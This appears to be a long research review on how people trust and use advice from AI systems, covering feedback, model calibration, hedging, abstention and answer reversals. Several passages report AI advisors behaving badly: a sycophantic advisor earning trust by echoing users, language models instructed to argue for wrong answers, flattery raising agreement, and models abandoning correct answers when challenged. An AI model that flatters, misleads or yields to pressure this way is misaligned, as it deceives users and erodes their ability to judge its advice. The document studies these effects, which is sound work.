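| User's accuracy on these questions | Agreement with an advisor who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an advisor who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an advisor who repeats the user's opinion |
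|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 59% | 100% |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 100% |
| 55% | 54% | 51% | 100% |

A user who is right 95 percent of the time can easily tell a good advisor from a poor one just from how often each agrees with them, but a user who is right 55 percent of the time can barely tell the two apart. It therefore makes sense for users to give more weight to agreement on answers they are confident about, provided that those answers are more accurate.

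Judging advisors by how often they agree with the user fails when the advisor's opinion depends on the user's. An advisor who repeats whatever the user thinks agrees every time but adds no information. A user who is right 70 percent of the time would still rank this advisor above an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, because the expert disagrees with about a third of the user's answers. A sycophantic AI system can earn trust this way, while an honest one risks losing trust when it corrects a confident mistake, which is when it is most useful.

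Shared errors cause the same problem even when the advisor doesn't flatter. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust was distorted in predictable ways when participants' and advisors' errors were correlated and there was no feedback. If a user and an AI system share a popular misconception, their agreement makes the system look reliable on a question where it is wrong.

Whether people count disagreement against an advisor can depend on what they already believe about it. In the small experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* with two identical but differently labelled advisors, participants got no feedback and rated each piece of advice for honesty. When advice was far from their own estimate, they tended to blame themselves if the label described the advisor as honest, and to call the advice deceptive if the label warned that the advisor might mislead them.

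### Seven advisors and a Bayesian benchmark

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested how well people use advice when they get plenty of feedback. In two experiments, 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and gave the percentage chance that they were right. They then saw an artificial advisor's direction and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisors, and earned more for accurate answers.

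The researchers built each advisor from the participant's own results. Six advisors differed from the participant in just one of accuracy, average confidence or discrimination, and matched the participant on the other two. The table also shows how many percentage points participants' final accuracy fell below the best achievable.

| Advisor | Difference from the participant | Shortfall, experiment 1 | Shortfall, experiment 2 |
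|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Right 20 points more often | 12 | 10 |
| Less accurate | Right 20 points less often | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| More confident | Average confidence 20 points higher | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Less confident | Average confidence 20 points lower | 4 | No clear gap |
| High discrimination | Correlation of 0.7 between confidence and being right | 8 | 6 |
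| No discrimination | Correlation of 0 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Alter ego | None | 4 | 4 |

Changing an advisor's average confidence without changing its accuracy changes its calibration. In the first experiment, participants were right 46 percent of the time but averaged 69 percent confidence. The more confident advisor therefore averaged almost 90 percent confidence and was badly overconfident, while the less confident one averaged about 50 percent and was close to calibrated.

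The benchmark is a Bayesian model that uses only the information the participant had, so participants aren't penalized for missing what they couldn't have known. It begins with no assumptions about how accurate, confident or discriminating either party is. On each trial, it calculates which true direction would most probably have produced both parties' directions and confidence ratings, and that direction is the best final answer. Once the true direction appears, the model updates its estimates of both parties for the next trial.

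In the first experiment, advice raised average accuracy from 42 to 51 percent, and the more accurate advisor raised it by 16 points. Participants still finished 6 points below that advisor, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The benchmark did about 6 points better than the advisor, which means the participants' own impressions were still useful.

Zonca and colleagues trace the losses to two errors in how participants combined information. One is egocentric discounting. The advisors were as accurate as the participants on average, so participants should have given the advice a weight of about 0.5. Their mean weight was 0.36, and it was below 0.5 even for the more accurate advisor. Participants also discounted the advisor's confidence. They responded to changes in their own confidence almost as strongly as they should have under the benchmark, but far too weakly to changes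 in the advisor's. The shortfall was more than seven times as large for the advisor's confidence as for their own.

The other error is failing to apply what one knows about an advisor to a particular answer. Participants noticed which advisor was more accurate and rated that advisor about 10 points above themselves. They also gave more weight to advice from more accurate advisors, but the increase was only about a third as large as it should have been. An advisor whose average confidence was 20 points higher gained almost as much weight as one who was right 20 points more often, even though participants saw the correct answer after every trial.

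Discrimination, or how much an advisor's confidence differs between right and wrong answers, was the hardest trait to learn. Participants' descriptions of each advisor's confidence when right and when wrong did not differ reliably between the high-discrimination and no-discrimination advisors. Instead, participants wrongly believed that the high-discrimination advisor was more accurate than they themselves were.

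The second experiment tested whether participants would use advice better if they knew the advisors' traits from the start. Before each block, a screen showed the accuracy and average confidence of both the participant and the advisor, with a chart of each one's confidence when right and when wrong. The 43 participants could now tell the advisors apart on every trait, but the mean weight was 0.35 and their use of advice was no closer to the benchmark overall. They responded somewhat better when the advisor was more confident than they were. A company that publishes its AI system's accuracy may therefore find that users understand the figure but hardly change how they use the advice.

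Participants varied widely around these averages. The top third at using advice gained 13 points of accuracy on average. The bottom third gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 points with the less accurate one. Participants whose own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy tended to use advice worse.

Judging the direction of dots for a small payment is very different from asking for advice in a conversation. The benchmark also ignores mental effort, so some of the shortfall may come from using a simple rule to save effort. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) found such a rule in another perceptual task with feedback on every trial. Participants estimated the proportions of two colours and then saw a machine's estimate. Some trusted the machine more when its estimate was far from their own, and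 others trusted it less, but the most common pattern was to average the two estimates regardless of the distance.

### AI advisors that are consistently right or wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the same problem in conversation. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most conditions the advisor was a large language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four discussions gave the advisor a track record. On the fifth question the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

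| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | The participant's most confident correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
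| 4, AI advisor | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

A bad record made the AI advisor much less persuasive when participants received feedback, but made no detectable difference when they didn't. The apparent preference for the inaccurate advisor in the third experiment, 48 percent against 38, could easily be due to chance. That experiment is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned participants to receive it or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

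The 67 percent in the third experiment measures overreliance. The advisor's last answer was always false, so the participants who accepted it gave up a correct answer in which they had been about 95 percent confident. Their decision was not foolish, because they had just learned that two of their other confident answers were wrong, and the advisor had corrected both. But the result shows that users can learn from a track record how often an advisor is right, but not whether it is right this time.

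Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could identify good advisors without feedback by whether the advisors agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that cue, which may explain why their participants did not learn without feedback. Every advisor agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions, and the participant was wrong about two of the four. Agreement would have been a poor guide anyway, because the researchers had chosen tricky questions, and 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

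Participants without feedback noticed some bad arguments. In the third experiment's conversations, when the advisor disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when that answer was true and 48 percent when it was false. Yet those who had resisted false arguments were no more sceptical of the advisor on the fifth question. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the advisor was unreliable.

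Even people who reached that conclusion didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent still adopted its final answer. Uncertainty explains some of this, since the researchers estimated that people this unsure would switch about 40 percent of the time by chance. Participants also couldn't say whether the advisor had made honest mistakes or, as was the case, had instructions to mislead them.

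### Human and AI advisors compared

In the fourth experiment, some participants received advice from another participant and others from OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers called both "an advisor". Across all discussions, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's 65 percent. On the first question where participant and advisor disagreed, before the advisor had any record, the figures were 83 and 50 percent. People relied on the AI advisor from the start, and mostly cut back when they saw it fail.

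A perfect record helped the AI advisor but did little for the human one. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors often couldn't explain why their assigned answer was right, so their explanations undermined them even when feedback confirmed the answer. When defending a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. The human advisors were also ordinary participants, and in about half of the conversations they had to argue against their own first answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would fare against a doctor or a solicitor.

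An analysis of all four experiments found that participants were more likely to change their minds and agree with an AI advisor that flattered them in its opening message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. But users who never learn whether the advice was right have little evidence to weigh against an advisor's pleasant manner.

The samples are narrow. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults recruited online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from the student samples. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and each participant had only five short conversations in one sitting.

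The advisors were also unlike real AI systems, which don't usually argue for answers they could recognise as false and aren't wrong every time. These differences could make real systems safer than the ones in the experiments, but they also make real systems' faults harder to learn. Four errors out of four should alert anyone who sees the correct answers, but a system that is right 90 percent of the time will make no errors in about two thirds of four-question trials.

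### Users who rarely learn the outcome

Feedback outside the laboratory is usually worse than in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take a long time to prove right or wrong, that a failed job application has many possible causes, and that some historical or personal questions are never settled.

Outcomes can also mislead. If an AI system wrongly recommends the 6:15 train, the traveller will still catch the plane 85 percent of the time and think the advice was good. A traveller who takes the 5:45 never finds out whether the later train would have arrived in time. If users get a clear outcome for one answer in twenty, they must ask about 200 questions to check ten answers, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

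A developer should therefore expect many of these users to trust an AI advisor from the first question and keep trusting it after it makes mistakes. Users are somewhat harder to mislead on subjects they already know, but people mostly ask for advice when they are unsure. From their pooled data, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI advisor would talk people out of a correct answer 82 percent of the time if they were 50 percent confident in it, and 60 percent of the time if they were 90 percent confident.

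Developers can't detect overconfidence from users' ratings either, because a high rating may only mean that the answer agreed with the user's view. They have to compare the system's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers, and correct that confidence before users see it.

The system can also make it easier for users to find out whether its advice was right. In a dispute over a deposit, it could name the clause in the tenancy agreement that would settle the matter, so that the tenant can look it up before writing to the landlord. Such pointers would be most useful beside the most confident answers, which participants in Sah and colleagues' study were least inclined to check. It is unclear whether users would follow them. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' second experiment made little use of the accurate information they were shown about their advisors, but looking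 up a specific clause takes less effort than using a table of past performance.

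## When an AI says it is unsure or declines to advise

An AI advisor's hedge improves a decision only if the model is less confident internally about the answers it gets wrong and its reply expresses that difference. The user must also notice the difference, interpret it correctly, and act on it sensibly, for example by checking or rejecting the answer. Recent experiments have found failures at every step.

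### What a model's confidence is worth

A language model writes in small units of text called tokens and computes a probability for each one. Researchers can read off those probabilities, ask the model how confident it is, or repeat a question and see whether the answers agree. These methods can give very different results.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which the AI has to pick the piece a person describes from 24 similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53 percent of the time, but its token probabilities averaged 97 percent. When the researchers separately asked it to assign a probability to each of the 24 pieces, it gave its pick 55 percent on average.

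When small models answer hard questions, their stated confidence can be less well calibrated than their token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. On easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, and sometimes better.

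Larger models do much better on trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 questions, and each model gave a confidence level with its answers. The calibration error in the table is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar confidence.

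| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 16% | 78 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro | 23% | 63 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 26% | 67 points |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU-Pro | 28% | 71 points |
| Phi-4-mini | MMLU-Pro | 29% | 61 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Puzzle pieces | 53% | 15 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 91% | 3 points |
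| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 92% | 5 points |

The low errors in the last two rows don't show that the models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because a model could do as well by giving the same high number with every answer. A better test is how often a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. DeepSeek Flash did so about 96 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 94 percent, though these trivia figures rest on only nine and eight wrong answers. GPT-4.1 reached 65 percent on the puzzle, and guessing would give 50 percent.

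Meyer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt that asked for confidence moved 4 to 9 percent of the same answers across an 80 percent threshold, so a system that hedges below that threshold would treat those answers differently depending on the prompt. Repeating the question was a worse guide to whether an answer was right than asking the model for a confidence number. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

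The puzzle study shows how this happens. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all became less certain when the instruction was vague, as they should. But when the researchers added pieces that closely resembled the right one, accuracy fell sharply and the models' uncertainty barely rose. The models often shifted most of their confidence to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. For an advisor, this is a worse failure than missing the vagueness of a request, because users can often see and fix a vague request themselves but need a warning about a plausible wrong answer.

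### From confidence to words

Even a model with a useful internal signal may not express it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the story rules out only one of them. If the blue box is one of the other two, the model should express uncertainty when asked "Is the pencil in the blue box?" It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of such cases when it answered in a sentence, where it could write "might", in 27 percent when it had the option of saying "I don't know", and in 80 percent when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The last figure may be inflated, since a model could give a 5 to mean that it is sure the story doesn't settle the question.

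Inside the network, certainty appears to be the default, while a small group of features produces words like "might". Strengthening twenty of these features corrected 32 of 34 errors in the sentences, but only 1 of 241 errors in the ratings. So a numerical rating isn't automatically more faithful than a word, at least in this one small model.

Models also use the same word for different levels of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) recorded how confident each of 13 models was, on average, when it used a phrase such as "I think". They measured confidence by sampling further answers and counting how many contradicted the first. GPT-5's average for a phrase differed from its confidence in a new sentence using that phrase by 11 points on the same test and by 26 points on a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro,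 the differences were 8 and 12 points.

Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order across tests, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tests fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably". Even whether it hedges is less informative than it seems, because this measure treats a misconception as high confidence if the model repeats it every time.

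Putting a known probability into words is easier for some models. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 predicted probabilities of an event, such as a flood. The models chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for matching phrases to likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. Giving the models summary figures didn't help, so the researchers concluded that the models had difficulty choosing the words.

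The low score for certainty is partly due to the test. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them. The score still penalised models that never used it. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4 scored 0.57.

An advisor can also express uncertainty by asking a question, but models seldom do. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5 percent of turns with images, GPT-5 on 16.7 percent and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent. GPT-5 asked on 22 percent of turns where the AI in the original recordings had picked the wrong piece, compared with 11 percent of other turns, which suggests its questions were at least somewhat well placed.

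### How users read a reply with no hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's answer. The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90 percent of the time, and chose to look up about 90 percent of the answers that opened with a hedge. They treated a plain "It's" almost exactly like an expression of certainty.

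Readers evidently treat an answer as confident unless it contains a hedge, so when a system hedges one answer in ten, they in effect take the other nine as confident. The 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely hedged unless prompted. When asked to express their confidence, they used more confident phrases than uncertain ones, and 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers traced part of this to training on human preferences, because the people who rated the models' answers were biased against uncertain ones. The students who preferred an overconfident financial advisor showed a similar bias, but the raters' bias also affected how the models answered.

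In a further experiment, participants gained points for relying on the AI's right answers, lost points for relying on its wrong ones, and saw the outcome each time. Five confidently worded errors among the first 20 questions lowered their scores, which stayed lower on the later questions, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy again.

### The early test of "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on how an AI's statements of uncertainty affect people's decisions. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

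In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made participants less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and participants' own answers became more accurate. General hedges had similar but weaker effects, none of them statistically significant. The paper reports the accuracy gain for first-person wording, although Poelitz and colleagues summarise the study as finding that hedging did not improve accuracy.

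That gain says more than it first appears to. When the AI is right on exactly half of a set of yes-or-no questions, a participant's accuracy follows directly from how often they agree with it:

accuracy = 1/2 + (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers) / 2

Hedging must have lowered agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones, because equal drops would have left accuracy unchanged. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance.

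The hedges were placed at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. Participants could follow the AI's links and search the web, and a search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. If so, even a poorly targeted hedge can help, but only when users can check the answer and are willing to do so. The AI's accuracy also mattered, because half of its answers were wrong and nearly half of the checks therefore had an error to find.

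### Hedges with and without knowledge of the errors

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effects of well-placed and badly placed hedges. In their puzzle, a person saw the target pattern and told the AI which pieces to place, but couldn't see the AI's board. The AI often just repeated the instruction ("I placed the pink piece"), so the person had no way to notice a mistake.

The 210 participants, adults living in the United Kingdom, took the point of view of the person instructing the AI. They read recorded exchanges in which the AI had picked the right piece 36 percent of the time. After each move, they rated how likely the move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded, on scales from 0 to 100. They then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction.

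Each participant saw one of five versions. The first used the AI's original messages, and another showed the board as well. The other three added a precise description of the piece, such as its colour and pattern, and two of these also hedged some of the moves. In one of those two, the researchers used the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they hedged whenever the model's belief was spread widely enough over the pieces, which a real system could do.

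| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| With description and hedges based on the actual errors | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| With description and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Original message, board visible | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description alone reduced overreliance by 21 points without making participants do worse on right moves. The AI sounded no less sure, but the description helped because participants could now compare the piece the AI had placed with the one they had asked for.

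Hedges based on the actual errors removed another 21 points. Participants who saw these hedges judged about as well as those who could see the board. No real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know its errors already. But the result shows that people use accurate warnings.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty made the AI sound just as unsure, but participants accepted fewer right moves and still accepted half of the wrong ones. This happened because, on the moves in this study, the model's stated belief separated right from wrong no better than chance. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69 percent) were wrong, compared with about 64 percent expected from hedging at random. Participants accepted right moves 49 percent of the time when they came with a hedge, and 87 percent of the time when the same moves came with only a description.

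The differences between this version and the plain description are not statistically significant. The 18-point drop in accepting right moves comes closest (p = 0.09). The study therefore gives no sign that the model's own hedges helped, and some sign that they hurt. Participants were judging recordings, so those who asked the AI to explain never got an explanation. In a live exchange, the only harm from a misplaced hedge might be one extra message.

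### When a poorly placed hedge is worth its cost

Whether the model's own hedges improve decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right. Count a decision as good if the person accepts a right move or declines to accept a wrong one, and let *p* be the share of moves that are right:

good decisions = *p* × acceptance of right moves + (1 − *p*) × (1 − acceptance of wrong moves)

Compared with the plain description, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by 6.9. If *p* is the share of moves that are right, the hedges increase the share of good decisions only when 6.9 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 18.5 × *p*, which requires *p* to be below 6.9 / (6.9 + 18.5), or about 27 percent.

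Even the AI in this study was more accurate than that. It was right 36 percent of the time, and at that accuracy the hedges reduce the share of good decisions from 56 to 54 percent. For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the hedges would reduce that share from 75 to 59 percent. The hedges based on the AI's actual errors lowered the share by 4.9 points when its move was right and raised it by 20.7 points when its move was wrong, so they beat the description only if the AI is right less than about 81 percent of the time.

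These thresholds rest on strong assumptions:

- Both errors are equally costly. If accepting a wrong move is three times as bad as failing to accept a right one, the threshold for the model's own hedges rises from 27 to 53 percent. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 79 percent.
- People would accept moves at the same rates whatever the AI's accuracy. In practice, users who see a more accurate AI at work would probably accept more.
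- Any response other than acceptance counts as rejection, even a request for an explanation.
- The measured acceptance rates are exact, although each comes from about 42 people and the differences could be due to chance.

The numbers are therefore rough, but in general, the more accurate an AI is, the better it has to target its hedges, because it has more right answers that it could hedge by mistake. In the puzzle study's full set of turns, a rule that hedged whenever GPT-4.1's uncertainty was above its median caught 57 percent of its errors but also hedged 46 percent of its right answers. If an AI gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, a rule with those rates would hedge 57 wrong answers and 414 right ones. Only one hedged answer in eight would be wrong, and a user who checked them all would soon stop bothering. A signal that caught 80 percent of the errors and hedged 5 percent of the right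 answers would flag 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, and checking those would be well worth a user's time.

The stated confidence of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia might support the better kind of rule. That may not hold for questions about a lease or a rash, because GPT-4.1's confidence was a worse guide on the harder turns that participants judged than across the whole puzzle data. Developers would have to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on the kind of question their users ask.

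### Marking uncertainty more finely

A long reply can contain well-known facts alongside a guess, and a single hedge on the whole reply doesn't show which part is the guess. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more specific ways to mark uncertainty with 192 American graduates, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. The AI was again right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty markings, another a single score for the whole answer, a third a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth red shading on individual words. All four groups could follow links or search the web.

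Shading individual words in red raised how often people agreed with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the AI was right and from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy hardly changed because, on yes-or-no questions where the AI is right half the time, it depends only on the gap between those two rates. The shading may make the unshaded text look verified, much as people read a plain statement as a confident one, but the study didn't test this.

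The step-by-step diagram did not change how often people agreed. People who saw it clicked fewer links and ran fewer searches than the group without markings, and they were less confident in their own answers. They seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking. Kim and colleagues' hedges were probably useful because they had the opposite effect. Relying on the scores instead of checking would be a mistake whenever the scores are overconfident, as the researchers note such estimates often are.

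Accuracy did not improve in any group. It was 66 percent without markings and between 62 and 65 percent with them, and the differences were not significant. The experiment can't show that the fineness of the markings itself caused the changes in behaviour, because the markings also differed in appearance and in how uncertainty was estimated. But the results are a good reason to record what users do after seeing a marking as well as whether they say they trust the answer, since a display that looks informative can still discourage the search that would have caught an error.

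### Declining to advise

An advisor can decline to answer rather than give doubtful advice. Users then fall back on their own judgment or look elsewhere. The effect on how they treat its later advice is harder to predict, because they may respect the advisor for declining when it is unsure or lose patience with it for not helping.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI sometimes declines to advise on personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each of the 455 participants in the analysis made eight decisions, answering first alone and then again after the AI's message. Every decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was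 likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available."

On the last two decisions, both groups received advice to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen. The effect of the earlier abstentions depended on how expert people considered themselves.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highest (115 people) | 38% accepted | 53% accepted |
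| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% accepted | 68% accepted |

The difference between the two groups' responses is statistically significant, but the drop among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Averaged over all participants, acceptance was about 64 percent with or without abstention, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that abstention has no effect.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from disregarding the AI's advice. Among those whose first answer was poor, acceptance was similar in both groups before any abstention (61 and 57 percent). Afterwards, it was 67 percent with the abstaining AI and 41 percent with the AI that always advised. An exploratory analysis suggests that these participants' final answers also became more accurate relative to everyone else's.

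Wolczynski and colleagues explain this by the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort with the abstaining AI, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale, while the others reported no change. But the researchers estimate that lower effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in acceptance, so something else probably explains most of it. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier.

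The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, and all the advice it gave was good, so each abstention withheld a sound recommendation. This design isolates how people react when the AI abstains, but it can't show whether abstaining on doubtful questions protects them from bad advice, which is the main reason to abstain. It also makes higher acceptance look safer than it would be with a fallible advisor, because accepting advice in this experiment could never make a decision worse.

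Low confidence alone does not justify declining to answer. A best guess that is probably wrong can still help a user who would do worse alone, as long as the advisor states how likely it is to be right. Silence is better when the user would do better without the answer, or when the user is likely to ignore the stated doubt and a mistake would be serious. A sensible rule for abstaining therefore needs an estimate of how well the particular user would do alone.

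Self-rated expertise is an unreliable stand-in for that estimate, because people's belief that they can manage without the AI does not reliably match their ability. Wolczynski and colleagues found that participants who rated their expertise higher responded better when the AI abstained, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced self-ratings with how often participants' first answers were good.

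## When an advisor changes its answer

An advisor can be inconsistent in several ways. It can reverse its answer during a conversation, as when an AI system tells a tenant that the landlord must return a deposit, then says the opposite after the tenant objects. Its answer can depend on wording, so that it says yes both to a tenant who asks "Must my landlord return my deposit?" and to one who asks "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" It can also contradict itself within one answer, by saying that the landlord must return the whole deposit and then that the landlord may keep part of it for cleaning.

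Users can easily notice a reversal, because both answers are on the screen, and they can notice a contradiction if they read closely. They rarely discover that an answer depends on how they worded the question, because most people ask only once. A system could therefore give opposite advice to thousands of people without any of them finding out.

Presenting balance is not a contradiction, since two options can both have real advantages.

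### Evidence or pressure

A reversal is justified if new evidence or a better argument has arrived since the first answer, and unjustified if only pressure has. Even an objection without a reason can be weak evidence, though, because people probably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (share of right answers that users object to / share of wrong answers that users object to)

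Suppose users object to 10 percent of a system's right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by four. If the system was 90 percent sure, it should now be 69 percent sure, so it should keep its answer and state a lower confidence. If it was 70 percent sure, it should now be 37 percent sure. On a yes-or-no question, it should then switch because the other answer is more likely, but if there are many possible answers, its original answer may still be the best guess.

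Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence that the answer is wrong, because someone who objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. A system that keeps its answer through two objections and changes it after the third is therefore yielding to pressure.

An objection can also prompt an advisor to recheck its work and find a real mistake. That reversal is justified, even though the user contributed only doubt. It is hard to tell from one conversation whether this happened, because a language model can write a plausible reason for either answer. Over many conversations, researchers can look at accuracy instead:

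change in accuracy = (share of answers that were wrong × rate at which wrong answers become right) − (share that were right × rate at which right answers become wrong)

A system that is right 90 percent of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one. To maintain that accuracy when it changes answers, it must correct wrong ones at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones.

### How people judge someone who backs down

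People often refuse to change a position they have taken in public. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) found that those who refuse look more confident but less intelligent.

In one experiment, 311 online participants played investors at a pitch competition. They read that a moderator had pointed out that an entrepreneur's profit forecast left out labour costs. The entrepreneur either corrected the forecast or insisted that it was right. On seven-point scales, participants rated the entrepreneur who corrected it as more intelligent (5.1 against 4.0) but less confident (4.5 against 5.7). They were also more willing to send that entrepreneur to the next round.

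A real competition showed a similar pattern. Of 84 entrepreneurs, 20 backed down when investors challenged them. The published figures imply that 11 of those 20 (55 percent) reached the final, compared with 11 of the 64 who held firm (17 percent). Those who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to advance. John and colleagues say 5.87 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The entrepreneurs who backed down may also have had better businesses or faced objections that were easier to accept.

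The penalty for standing firm depends on the setting. In another experiment, participants chose between two job candidates, one who had backed down in a debate when faced with factual evidence against their position and one who hadn't. For an engineering job, 73 percent chose the candidate who had backed down, compared with only 49 percent for a job as a motivational speaker. When the issue was a matter of opinion, people who backed down seemed less intelligent than people who didn't.

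Observers therefore see a consistent advisor as more confident and, on matters of opinion, more intelligent. They judge it less favorably for being consistent when they can see that the evidence contradicts its answer. Participants in these experiments could see this because the researchers told them that the objection was factual. A user who asks an AI system about tenancy law often can't tell a good objection from a bad one, and may notice only that the system changed its answer.

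Harvard later investigated Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, over evidence of fraud in four studies in other papers, none of which are described here. Simmons (2024) recounts the case in *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*. Simmons is one of the researchers who raised the concerns and whom Gino is suing for defamation.

### How language models respond to a challenge

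John and colleagues attribute human stubbornness to embarrassment. Language models have more often had the opposite fault of giving up right answers too easily. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?*. In their FlipFlop experiment, they asked ten models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged each answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

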